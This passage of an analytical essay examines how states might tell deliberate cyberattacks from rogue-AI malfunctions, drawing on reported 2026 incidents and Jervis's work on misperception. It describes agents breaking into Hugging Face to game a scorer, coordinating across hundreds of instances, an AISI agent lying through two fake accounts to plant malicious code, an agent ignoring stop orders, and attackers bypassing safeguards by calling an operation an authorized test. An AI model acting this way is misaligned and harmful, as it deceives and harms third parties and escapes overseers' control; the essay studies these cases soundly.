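Rival states may also be unable to identify a malfunction by sharing information, as the two friendly companies did. OpenAI told Hugging Face which credentials it had found, and Hugging Face said which of them it had replaced. If B told A which stolen passwords it had changed, and A had ordered the attack, A would learn which thefts B had noticed. If A volunteered a list of the passwords its system had collected, it would be confessing to espionage. Both would have reason to keep quiet, so they might take much longer to identify a malfunction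 than the week the companies needed.

Hugging Face accepted OpenAI's explanation on the day of the admission. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. China had rejected an equally prompt American admission after the Belgrade bombing. Hugging Face had its own evidence that fitted OpenAI's account, including credentials and an outside account that appeared in both companies' investigations. It also had no quarrel with OpenAI, which was offering to help improve its defences. The case cannot show whether the evidence or the lack of a quarrel mattered more.

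### What the agents were after

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, a test of exploiting weaknesses in software, and had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion a week later in its own reconstruction. This is a sensible inference from what the agents took. Most people would assume that a student who broke into an examiner's office and copied files about the exam wanted the answers.

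*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how their automated scorer worked. The investigation, done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the code that would count as a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it and disqualify them.

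The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

No investigator at Hugging Face could have guessed this from the break-in, and even OpenAI's first explanation was too simple. If a rogue AI closed B's port, its reason might be just as unrelated to events between the two countries. B's analysts would choose among motives that make sense for a government, such as the fishing dispute, and might not consider the true one. Their failure to find an innocent explanation would therefore be weak evidence that A's leaders ordered the closure.

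Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Forlini's article, by contrast, suggests that the agents may not even have considered their work cheating. The finding by Wijk and colleagues makes the incident a case of rogue AI and not a simple technical fault.

Wijk and colleagues also examined how centralized the attack was. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They had something like a chain of command. One agent assigned work to others, which often passed parts of it on, and the agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other's work. But the busiest coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, other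 coordinators emerged as the attack grew, and the agents sometimes conflicted.

If B's intelligence service had intercepted those messages, it would have seen orders, specialists and recruiters, and could reasonably have concluded that it was looking at a military unit. Its only mistake would have been to assume that a human was at the top of the chain of command.

Hugging Face may have seen more unity than there was. The summary of its 27 July timeline refers to "the agent" throughout, as though a single agent had sought the test solutions. This wording may be only a convenience, since Hugging Face's first disclosure had mentioned a swarm, and the company saw mainly what the agents did outside OpenAI. But a reader who knew only that summary would attribute the work of about 700 agents to one mind, which is close to the error Jervis described.

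The METR investigation took six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. Despite these limits, their finding about the motive has better support than the earlier accounts, which relied more on what the agents took, because the researchers could read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do.

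### The student who argued with an AI

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, an agent misbehaved at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get harmful code into a public software project.

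Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the code and warned the project. Two users replied that it was harmless. He told Reuters (2026) that their arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, but he tested the code, asked an AI chatbot to check it and stood by his warning. He thought he had caught a human hacker because, he said, "it was clearly lying to me". AISI later told him that a single AI agent had been operating both accounts.

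Demir was right that the code was malicious and that he was being lied to, but he wrongly took the lying as a sign of a human being. Most people would have thought the same in July 2026, and AISI says that it had never before seen such deception in the real world without specific prompting. Lying is now much weaker evidence of a human, so an investigator in B who intercepts a lie from A's system can no longer take it as proof that a person sent it.

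He also mistook one agent for two people, whereas Hugging Face later described hundreds of agents as one. AI can apparently lead observers to see either too many actors or too few. The project's owner rejected the code "for security reasons", but Reuters could not reach him, and there is no record of whom he suspected.

According to SC Media (2026), the agent had in fact acted on another mistaken belief, that getting into this developer's projects would give it control of a system in the exercise. AISI has not established whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

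AISI discovered the problem faster than OpenAI had. The behaviour began on 25 July, a security alert went off on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring that flagged unusual traffic, and nobody was watching the exercise as it ran. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have first heard about the problem from Demir.

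This case is the closest to the port, because a government agency operated the agent. The agent invented false identities and tried to plant malicious code, as an intelligence service might. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and had not told them to leave real people alone. If the project had belonged to a Russian ministry, Russian officials might have found the official explanation hard to believe. The agent's targets were private individuals, and AISI told them what had happened before they had any reason to suspect the British government.

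### If the owner had been a rival

Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company. He thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis. He is guessing, but his example is useful because it changes only who owned the model. The logs, the five datasets and the agents' peculiar motive would all have been the same. American officials might have had some reason to be more suspicious, since Beijing has more to gain from entering an American platform than OpenAI does. But that difference would justify a completely different verdict only if it outweighed all the evidence that pointed to a test.

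Some observers suspected a plan even though the owners were American and British. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. Those commentators were treating a malfunction as deliberate, and they could point to a motive, since AI companies benefit when people think their models are powerful. But the theory fits the evidence poorly. AISI has no model to sell, and OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the hacking and published an account of the warnings it had missed, which would be a damaging way to advertise.

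At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. An organisation that noticed the intrusion in April could have blamed criminals or a foreign government for three months before learning that the intruder was an AI model.

That leaves very few cases in which both the first belief and the later finding are known. Most of the victims in 2026 were companies or private individuals, and the owners were in friendly countries and willing to admit responsibility. No state is publicly known to have been harmed by a hostile rival's malfunctioning military AI. Hugging Face could wait for an explanation because it had no army and nobody was pressing it to retaliate. It also could not do much harm by being wrong about an attacker it had not named. B's cabinet would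 be under far more pressure, and it would know from the start whom to blame.

Such cases are also hard to count, because some unsolved intrusions may be malfunctions that the owner never noticed or never admitted. The Hugging Face attack is known to be a malfunction only because OpenAI found the matching credentials and said so. Otherwise it would have been recorded as a successful attack by unknown criminals using AI. When OpenAI searched its records, it found that agents had used other people's credentials on Hugging Face on 26 May, in an incident apparently unconnected with the July attack. AISI is also checking its past tests for anything it missed.

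If B's analysts estimate the base rate of malfunctions only from those that somebody admitted, their estimate will be too low. It will probably be furthest off for secretive governments, which have the most reason to hide their failures. B's records would list no AI accidents for a state that had always concealed them, just as they would for a state that had never had any.

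## The opposite mistake: excusing ordered acts as the work of subordinates or rogue AI

After July 2026, B's officials could now explain the port shutdown as the act of a rogue AI. If A's leaders had ordered the shutdown, they could give the same explanation as an excuse and point to real precedents. Jervis gave reasons to expect that people who have lived through a shock will interpret the next event as similar to it. Governments have also, several times, excused a foreign leader for things he decided himself.

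### Why a first case changes what people see

People recognize things more easily when they already have a concept for them. Jervis took some of his evidence for this from the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who in the 1940s briefly showed people playing cards. Some cards had the wrong colours, such as red spades. People needed longer to identify these, and at first sometimes took them for normal cards. Once they had correctly identified one, they spotted others much faster.

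Jervis distinguished three positions an observer can be in. He may lack a concept, he may know it but think it describes nothing real, or he may accept that such things exist but not believe he is facing one. British and French statesmen of the 1930s were in the third position, since they knew that Napoleons were possible but did not think Hitler was one. Jervis expected a mistake to be hardest to correct when the observer lacks the concept and easiest when he has only failed to apply it. Before July 2026, many officials had probably heard of rogue AI but thought of it as fiction. The attack on Hugging Face convinced them that it was real, so they should need less evidence to recognize the next case.

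That would be an improvement if they only got quicker at spotting real cases. The playing card experiment can't show whether people also start seeing things that aren't there, because every red spade was actually shown to them. Jervis mentions another experiment, by Israel Goldiamond and William Hawkins, in which training led people to "recognize" an expected stimulus that nobody had shown them.

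Hans Toch and Richard Schulte studied police students, who are a little closer to B's officials. They used a viewer to show a violent picture to one eye and a harmless picture to the other, and asked the students what they saw. Advanced students reported more violence than beginners. Jervis pointed out that nobody can say which group perceived the pictures more accurately, or whether the trained students would make better decisions. Police officers meet a lot of violence, so they may be right to expect it. Similarly, an analyst in B who has spent months studying runaway agents will see them more readily, and whether that is a bias depends on how common they are.

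Officials in the same government have different training, too. DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from sales, accounting and production the same facts about a company and asked what would be best for the whole firm. The executives' answers heavily reflected their own departments. B's AI institute might therefore see a runaway test in the port's logs while its counterintelligence service sees an operation. One office could become more inclined to excuse an adversary's acts while others do not.

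Jervis also listed reasons why one past event comes to mind instead of another, most of which have nothing to do with the case at hand. An official is more likely to think of an event if it had serious consequences for his country, if he was personally involved or if he knows few alternatives. Recent events are more likely to meet several of these conditions. The philosopher George Santayana warned that people who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it, but Jervis suggested that those who do remember it are condemned to make "the opposite mistakes". Norway stayed out of the First World War while sympathizing with the Allies, which made Norwegians confident that they could stay out of the next one. Germany invaded in 1940, and the lesson Norway drew from this helped bring it into NATO.

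This is only partly a reason to expect a swing over AI. Norway changed course because its old policy had failed badly. The July incidents gave officials a vivid idea of an AI malfunction, but no government is publicly known to have retaliated against a rival for what turned out to be one. Officials therefore have no such failure to regret and overcorrect for. A swing might be much stronger after a state has bombed someone over a software fault.

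A shock can also leave statesmen suspicious of the particular state that caused it. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen believed for at least ten years that Bismarck had aggressive plans, although by then he mainly wanted to keep things as they were. If A had once ordered an attack on B's banks, B's memory of that attack would compete with its memory of July. A state with a clean record would find it easier to convince others that its AI was to blame.

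### Leaders whom foreigners excused

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk. The US government claimed it was a weather plane that had strayed off course. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive, but said he was willing to believe President Eisenhower had known nothing about the flight. In response, the State Department conceded that the plane had probably been gathering intelligence but said that nobody in Washington had authorized the flight.

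That was false, because Eisenhower had personally approved it. Within days he publicly accepted responsibility. The excuse would have spared him a quarrel with Moscow, but it would have let the world believe that his subordinates could send aircraft over a nuclear rival without his knowledge. Khrushchev then demanded an apology at the Paris summit, which collapsed. A's president would face a similar choice over the port, since blaming the system would mean saying that he couldn't control it.

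It is unclear whether Khrushchev believed what he suggested. He had toured the United States the previous autumn and staked a good deal on better relations with Eisenhower. Blaming the CIA could allow the summit to go ahead, so he had reason to offer Eisenhower that excuse even if he did not believe it.

Western leaders seem to have been more sincere about Stalin. Churchill saw him as cordial in person but as having something grim behind him in council. When Soviet behaviour hardened after the Yalta conference of February 1945, some American officials guessed that the Politburo had criticized Stalin for conceding too much. As late as 1948, President Truman told a crowd that he liked "old Joe" but that Stalin was a prisoner of the Politburo. But historians who have used the Soviet archives since the 1990s say that Stalin's colleagues feared him and rarely opposed him on foreign policy. Stalin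 encouraged the mistake when it suited him. At Yalta he told Roosevelt that without concessions in Asia he would have trouble explaining to the Soviet people why they should fight Japan.

British diplomats had placed similar hopes in moderates around Hitler. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin from 1937, regarded Hermann Göring as a moderate and feared that a firm British line would drive Hitler towards extremists such as Joachim von Ribbentrop. Hitler's subordinates did differ over policy. Göring preferred a negotiated settlement over Czechoslovakia in 1938, and Hjalmar Schacht gave up the economics ministry after objecting to the pace of rearmament. But these differences mattered less than Henderson thought, because Hitler made the decisions.

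These observers made the opposite of the error Jervis describes in his ninth hypothesis by thinking power in the other government was more divided than it was. But they were mostly explaining a government's general conduct, and only Khrushchev was discussing who had ordered a particular act.

### Manchuria, where the army was acting on its own

On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, set off a small explosion on the line. They blamed Chinese troops and used this as a pretext to seize the city of Mukden. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered the attack and tried to contain it, although some officers on the army's general staff sympathized with the plotters or knew of their plans.

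Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, was largely right about the situation. He thought the army had more or less mutinied and that Japan's foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, was trying to restrain it. He therefore let Tokyo know that he was watching but avoided public threats, which he feared would help the nationalists against Shidehara.

Stimson's patience did not work. The army kept advancing, the cabinet fell in December, and its successor largely went along with the conquest. In January 1932, after Japanese troops had taken Jinzhou, Stimson announced that the United States would not recognize the results. By then an unauthorized act had become Japanese policy. His restraint had other causes besides his view of Tokyo. President Hoover opposed sanctions, and the United States, deep in the Depression, did not want a war in Asia.

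B might therefore choose a bad policy even if it judges the attack on the port correctly. If an officer in A used the system to attack the port and A's president cannot discipline him, B gains little by waiting for the president to act. A's leaders could also come to approve of an unauthorized attack afterwards, for example if it wins A a better fishing agreement.

People later remembered Manchuria as aggression that nobody had stopped. According to Jervis, when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Truman first thought of the Japanese invasion of Manchuria. Tokyo had not ordered the first attack there, but knowing that did not help in deciding what to do about Korea.

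### Whether wishes or familiarity explain the excuses

Jervis attributed the perception of centralization to unfamiliarity. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, the people who saw divisions in a foreign government would be those who knew it best, and they would usually be right.

| Observer | What he hoped for | How well he knew the other government | Who had decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev, 1960 | A successful summit | One long visit | Eisenhower |
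| Churchill and Truman on Stalin | Continued cooperation | Met Stalin, knew little of the Politburo | Stalin |
| Henderson on Hitler | A settlement with Germany | Lived in Berlin and met its leaders often | Hitler |
| Stimson, 1931 | Peace, with Shidehara still in office | Had dealt with Japanese diplomats for years | Officers in Manchuria |

All of them hoped for good relations, but some knew the other government better than others. Henderson saw a great deal of the German government and was still wrong about it. This suggests that hope explains the mistake better than unfamiliarity does, but the evidence is weak because the table includes nobody who wanted good relations and still blamed the leader. Such cases are easy to find. Kennedy badly wanted a settlement on 27 October 1962, but he still took the attack on Major Anderson's plane to mean that Soviet orders had changed. China was negotiating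 to join the World Trade Organization when it rejected the American account of the Belgrade bombing.

Jervis himself doubted that wishes have much influence. He thought that when people want one thing and expect another, they usually see what they expect. In the 1960s American officials would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, yet they took ambiguous evidence to mean the opposite. He also suspected that many apparent cases of wishful thinking come from a mistaken theory. The Americans who misjudged the political mood in Cuba in April 1961 may have believed that Communist governments are always unpopular.

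The leaders' expectations explain these cases somewhat better than their wishes do. Churchill and Truman had based their policies on the belief that they could do business with Stalin. When the Soviet Union behaved badly, they could give up that belief or blame somebody else in Moscow. Kennedy wanted peace, but he had no such belief to protect because he did not trust Khrushchev, who had just put missiles in Cuba after denying it.

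The evidence fits another of Jervis's suggestions less well. He thought that states which suddenly acquire an important common interest overestimate how much they agree. He expected this to be worst in countries like the United States before 1950, whose beliefs implied that they could cooperate only with "good" states. Britain, with its tradition of limited cooperation, should have been less prone to this mistake, but Churchill excused Stalin about as freely as the Americans did.

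Experience still affects what people notice, sometimes to their advantage. Robert Coulondre, the French ambassador in Berlin in 1939, had served in Moscow and worried that Hitler and Stalin would make a deal. He noticed that Hitler left out his usual attack on Russia in a speech that April, and he spent the summer warning Paris. As with Churchill and Chamberlain, Jervis could find little difference between how Coulondre and Henderson selected their evidence.

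If excusing A depends on prior trust, B is unlikely to excuse it over the port during a fishing dispute. B would be more tempted if its prime minister had just signed a treaty with A's president and called him a man of his word. The prime minister and the voters he had persuaded might then sincerely decide that the system had gone rogue.

### The attacks on Taiwan

Over four days in July 2026, AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The attackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), a Focus Taiwan article citing the Financial Times. Dream, an Israeli AI company, found the intrusion.

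This was a good opportunity to blame a rogue AI. Dream published its findings on 12 August, three weeks after OpenAI had admitted that its models attacked Hugging Face. The attackers had also used OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a history of misbehaviour. In February, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to wait for her approval, and it carried on when she ordered it to stop.

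Taiwan's digital ministry nevertheless blamed overseas hackers, who it said had combined manual work with AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, a Reuters report. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted there, said "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the victim and set an objective. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, Kevin Surace, the head of a security company, also said that humans had selected the targets, but he called the attack near-autonomous because the AI then had considerable freedom in pursuing them.

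So the July incidents had not made these observers blame AI for everything that agents do. But the observers had unusually good evidence. Dream recovered the agents' working files (1,395 of them, according to SecurityBrief Asia), and these showed how the framework assigned separate agents to different targets and techniques. Internal communications were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. A careful analyst who had never heard of Hugging Face would have reached the same verdict, so the case rules out only a very strong shift toward blaming AI. A weaker shift would show up in attacks where the victim has little more than a list of broken machines.

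Some of the coverage went beyond the evidence by attributing the attack to a state. Dream thought the operators were probably connected to China, but it did not link them to a state or a known group. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* says in its opening summary that "China launched" the attack. SC Media called it a nation-state attack, but also reported that Taiwan had not said which country was responsible. The operators could have been officers under orders, contractors who sell to several customers, or criminals.

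Suspicion of Beijing is still reasonable. Taiwan's National Security Bureau says that Chinese cyberattacks on key infrastructure there averaged 2.63 million a day in 2025, some timed to coincide with military drills. Headline shorthand is also poor evidence of what anyone believes. The ministry was more careful, saying that it had determined where the attacks came from but not disclosing the answer. It may have wanted to protect its sources or avoid a quarrel, and neither motive implies that it excused anybody.

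Beijing had not offered an excuse for the attack when the story appeared, so the attack does not show how Taiwan would respond to one. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately reply to Reuters.

The operators reportedly got past the model's safeguards by telling it that the operation was an authorized security test. Il Foglio describes an agent working for another pro-Chinese group that fell for the same lie. Attackers use the lie to get past safeguards rather than to prepare an excuse, but it could mislead investigators in later cases, because the agents' own notes may describe an ordered attack as a test. The notes of OpenAI's runaway agents would also describe a test, because those agents really were in one. If B's investigators found the words "authorized exercise" throughout the records of A's system, they might conclude that a test had escaped. The words would be weak evidence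 unless B also knew who had typed them.

A state that runs its own models can hide the instructions it gives them. Il Foglio reports that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky has installed models locally, where no outside company can read its instructions. No company in OpenAI's position could then search its records and admit what happened.

### "The AI did it"

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all said in effect that their AI did something nobody ordered, and there is good reason to believe them. Every true case makes the next claim easier to believe, even if it is false, because the victim will think such acts are more common.

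People had begun using AI as an excuse well before July 2026. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. By the tribunal's account, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered Air Canada to pay. Nobody thought the airline had told the chatbot to mislead him, so the question was who should pay for an error. A court can settle that without deciding what anyone intended.

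In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization. This blamed a subordinate for what the AI did, as A would in the port case by blaming the officer and clearing the machine. Some critics suspected Musk, who had often made similar claims about South Africa. No public evidence shows that he ordered the change, and outsiders cannot check the company's account.

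Later that year, President Trump said that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. He had been asked about a video of someone throwing objects out of a White House window, and had suggested that AI probably generated it, although his press office had already given an innocent explanation of what it showed. He was talking about faked footage, which is a different excuse from rogue AI because it denies that the event took place.

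Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested that kind of denial in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, in which politicians falsely dismissed reports of their own scandals as misinformation. The politicians gained support when the scandal had been reported in text, but the excuse mostly failed when there was video. If this carries over, A's story about a rogue system would work best when B has only second-hand evidence of what happened. But B's public has much less reason than a politician's own voters to want the excuse to be true.

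Commentators on the July attack mostly responded to the excuse by discussing responsibility instead of intention. In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Werner accepts that the AI acted on its own but considers this irrelevant to who is to blame. He holds the company accountable for building a system that could act autonomously, testing it with reduced constraints and failing to contain it. He argues that nobody would accept the same excuse from a bank whose fraud software had frozen every customer's account. Werner works for a security company, which could profit from concern about such attacks, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

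B could adopt this approach with A. Suppose B charges A 100 million for any damage A's systems do, and adds 400 million in sanctions if A ordered the attack. A false excuse then saves A 400 million instead of 500 million. Holding owners responsible therefore makes the excuse less valuable, but A still gains by lying. B could remove that gain by charging 500 million in both cases. But a state whose software had really failed would then have no reason to admit it, and might stay silent while the system moved on to the next port.

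Security experts have also objected to the idea that such incidents are bound to happen. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, says that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticizes the heads of AI companies for presenting rogue behaviour as inevitable. If they are right, A cannot excuse the incident at the port as unavoidable. But their criticism is about carelessness, not about what A's leaders wanted.

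The excuse may also be partly true. Il Foglio describes a session, observed by Unit 42 security researchers, in which a model failed to exploit a weakness, rated the target as low-value and searched for a better one, though no human had asked it to change targets. If A's leaders had ordered their system to disrupt B's trade and the system had picked the port by itself, A's foreign ministry could truthfully say that nobody had chosen the port. B would be wrong to treat that statement as a denial that A's leaders ordered the disruption.

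### When the imagined planner is a machine

B might accept that A's leaders are innocent and then make the mistake Jervis described about the AI instead, seeing one plan behind unrelated events. Suppose that in the month after the port closes, a ferry company in B loses its bookings and the traffic lights fail in the capital. Officials who have just learned about rogue AI may think a single system planned all three failures. But the causes could equally be a runaway mapping program at the port, a full hard disk at the ferry company and a contractor who dug through a cable in the capital.

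AI researchers call it scheming when an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for signs of it outside the laboratory. They collected 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems posted on X and scored the reports from 0 to 9. They found 698 incidents that scored at least 5 between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater discussion of the subject does not seem to explain the whole increase. The increase could still reflect wider use of agents, which gives people more misbehaviour to post.

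Not all of the 698 incidents were schemes, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert. The first behaviour on their list is a single action that goes against the user's intentions. They are open about this, and say that they detected no catastrophic scheming. But a minister who hears that researchers found nearly 700 scheming-related incidents in six months may well assume that every one was a case of scheming.

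The way people report these incidents could also make them look planned. Shaffer Shane and colleagues value screenshots partly because users often add a comment on why the behaviour looked like scheming. One user they quote gave a motive in the caption, writing that one model lied to another because it was refusing to transcribe a video. Users have less reason to post an agent's dull mistakes, so a collection of posts will probably make AI look more purposeful than it is.

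The deletion of Yue's emails can support both readings. The agent deleted messages and ignored repeated orders to stop, which looks like defiance. Yue's explanation was that her inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait in the process. If she is right, the agent was not resisting her. The emails were gone either way, but an engineer would fix a memory fault quite differently from a hostile goal.

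Repeating a task can help to separate the two. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into bias, meaning errors that recur in the same direction, and variance, meaning errors that differ from one attempt to the next:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A value near 0 means the model keeps failing in the same way, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. A value near 1 means its failures are scattered. They found that failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned and acted, which suggests that some future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than plots.

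If A's engineers ran the mapping system 100 times against a copy of the port and it stopped the cranes in 95 runs, something systematic would be wrong. That would not prove the system had a goal, because a misplaced decimal point could also cause the same error repeatedly. If the system stopped the cranes twice, opened the gates once and otherwise worked normally, an accident would be more likely. But a system that misbehaved only when it detected no monitoring could produce the same results.

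Researchers can read too much into what machines do as easily as ministers can. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared the study of scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and attributed human abilities to the animals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept several criticisms of this kind, including that some experiments may prompt a model to act as an evil AI. They still think the behaviour is worrying, and the July attack supports their view, since METR's investigators found agents that knew they were acting wrongly.

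A tendency to see plans could therefore lead B to excuse A. Suppose A's leaders had ordered the attacks on the port, the ferries and the traffic lights, one after another, to wear B down. Before 2026, B's analysts would have taken the coordination as a sign that a government had planned the attacks. Analysts who now associate that kind of persistence with rogue AI might instead conclude that A had lost control of its system.

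## Trials of remedies: what helps observers tell an order from a malfunction

If B's analysts learned to suspect software faults more readily, they would blame A's leaders for fewer malfunctions but excuse more of the attacks that those leaders ordered. In signal detection theory, such a remedy only moves the analysts' threshold, which is how strong the evidence of an order has to be before they conclude that there was one. A different remedy might improve their discrimination, which is how well they tell ordered acts from malfunctions.

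The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of ordered acts judged ordered) − z(share of malfunctions judged ordered)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An analyst who can only guess will score 0, however suspicious he is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose B can send its analysts on one of two courses.

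| | Ordered acts judged ordered | Malfunctions judged ordered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Course that lowers suspicion | 69% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Course that improves discrimination | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |

Both courses halve the share of malfunctions that B blames on A's leaders. They would look equally good in a trial that showed analysts only malfunctions, even though after the first course B would miss 31% of ordered attacks instead of 10%.

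Lowering suspicion can still be worthwhile if punishing a malfunction is much more harmful than ignoring an attack. In an example with 80 ordered acts and 20 malfunctions, B retaliates whenever it concludes that an act was ordered. If punishing a malfunction is three times as harmful as ignoring an attack, lowering suspicion barely reduces B's total losses, from 44 to 43, while the second course reduces them to 26. If it is ten times as harmful, lowering suspicion reduces them from 128 to 85.

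### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who brought Jervis's idea to intelligence analysts, also devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts draw a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the port case, they would set aside the fishing dispute, because a software fault could have happened during a dispute just as easily as an attack could. ACH is meant to prevent the mistake Jervis describes in his last hypothesis, which is overlooking how well the evidence fits other theories.

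American and British guides for analysts recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but it has done poorly in trials. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to do a task with or without ACH. The researchers knew the correct probabilities for the task. The analysts trained in ACH skipped some steps. There was mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

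Analysts using ACH were also less likely to use base rates. The method has no step for them, and Dhami and colleagues point out that its results will differ from those given by Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. If leaders order 80% of incidents like the one at the port, B's analysts would have this problem with ACH.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports the accuracy results from the same experiment, so the two articles are evidence from one trial. Analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its final estimates. With about 25 analysts in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

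A 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues is closer to the port case. They asked professionals what had caused the 1989 gun turret explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible explanations included accidents and a deliberate act by a crew member, whom the US Navy had at first blamed. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. The experiment used only one explosion, so it cannot show whether ACH would help people recognize both accidents and deliberate acts.

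ACH might also give an odd result for the port. Hardly any evidence is inconsistent with rogue AI, since such a system could be skilful or clumsy and could hit almost any target. That explanation would therefore do well on the grid. It would do less well under Bayes' rule, because an explanation that allows for everything cannot make any particular outcome very likely.

Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. B could do the same in an afternoon with estimates that its engineers and generals had written down separately, but this would help only if they did not all share the same error.

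### Training that starts from base rates

The best evidence for a remedy comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of political events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course of less than an hour. Among other things, it taught them to start with how often similar events had happened and then adjust for the details of the case.

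Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, depending on the year. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The improvement is useful but small. An analyst who gave an 80% probability to an order that nobody had given would score 0.64, and a forecast of 76% would improve that score by about 10%.

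An analysis of the first two years found that the training improved both calibration (whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) and resolution, which is close to discrimination. The training therefore did more than make people cautious. In a later reanalysis, Ville Satopää and colleagues attributed much of the gain to less random scatter in people's judgements.

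Nobody has shown that the same training would help B's analysts judge what happened at the port. The course taught several skills at once, so the base-rate advice may explain only part of the improvement. The forecasters also learned within months whether they had been right, while B's analysts might never find out who stopped the cranes. The analysts would also lack a reliable base rate.

### Taking the rival's perspective

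Another common suggestion is that officials imagine the situation as the rival sees it. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2024. In both countries they found signs of the psychological biases behind the security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures look threatening to the other. They concluded that scholars had overstated how much perspective-taking helps, and that it can backfire when people feel the other side threatens their identity or goals.

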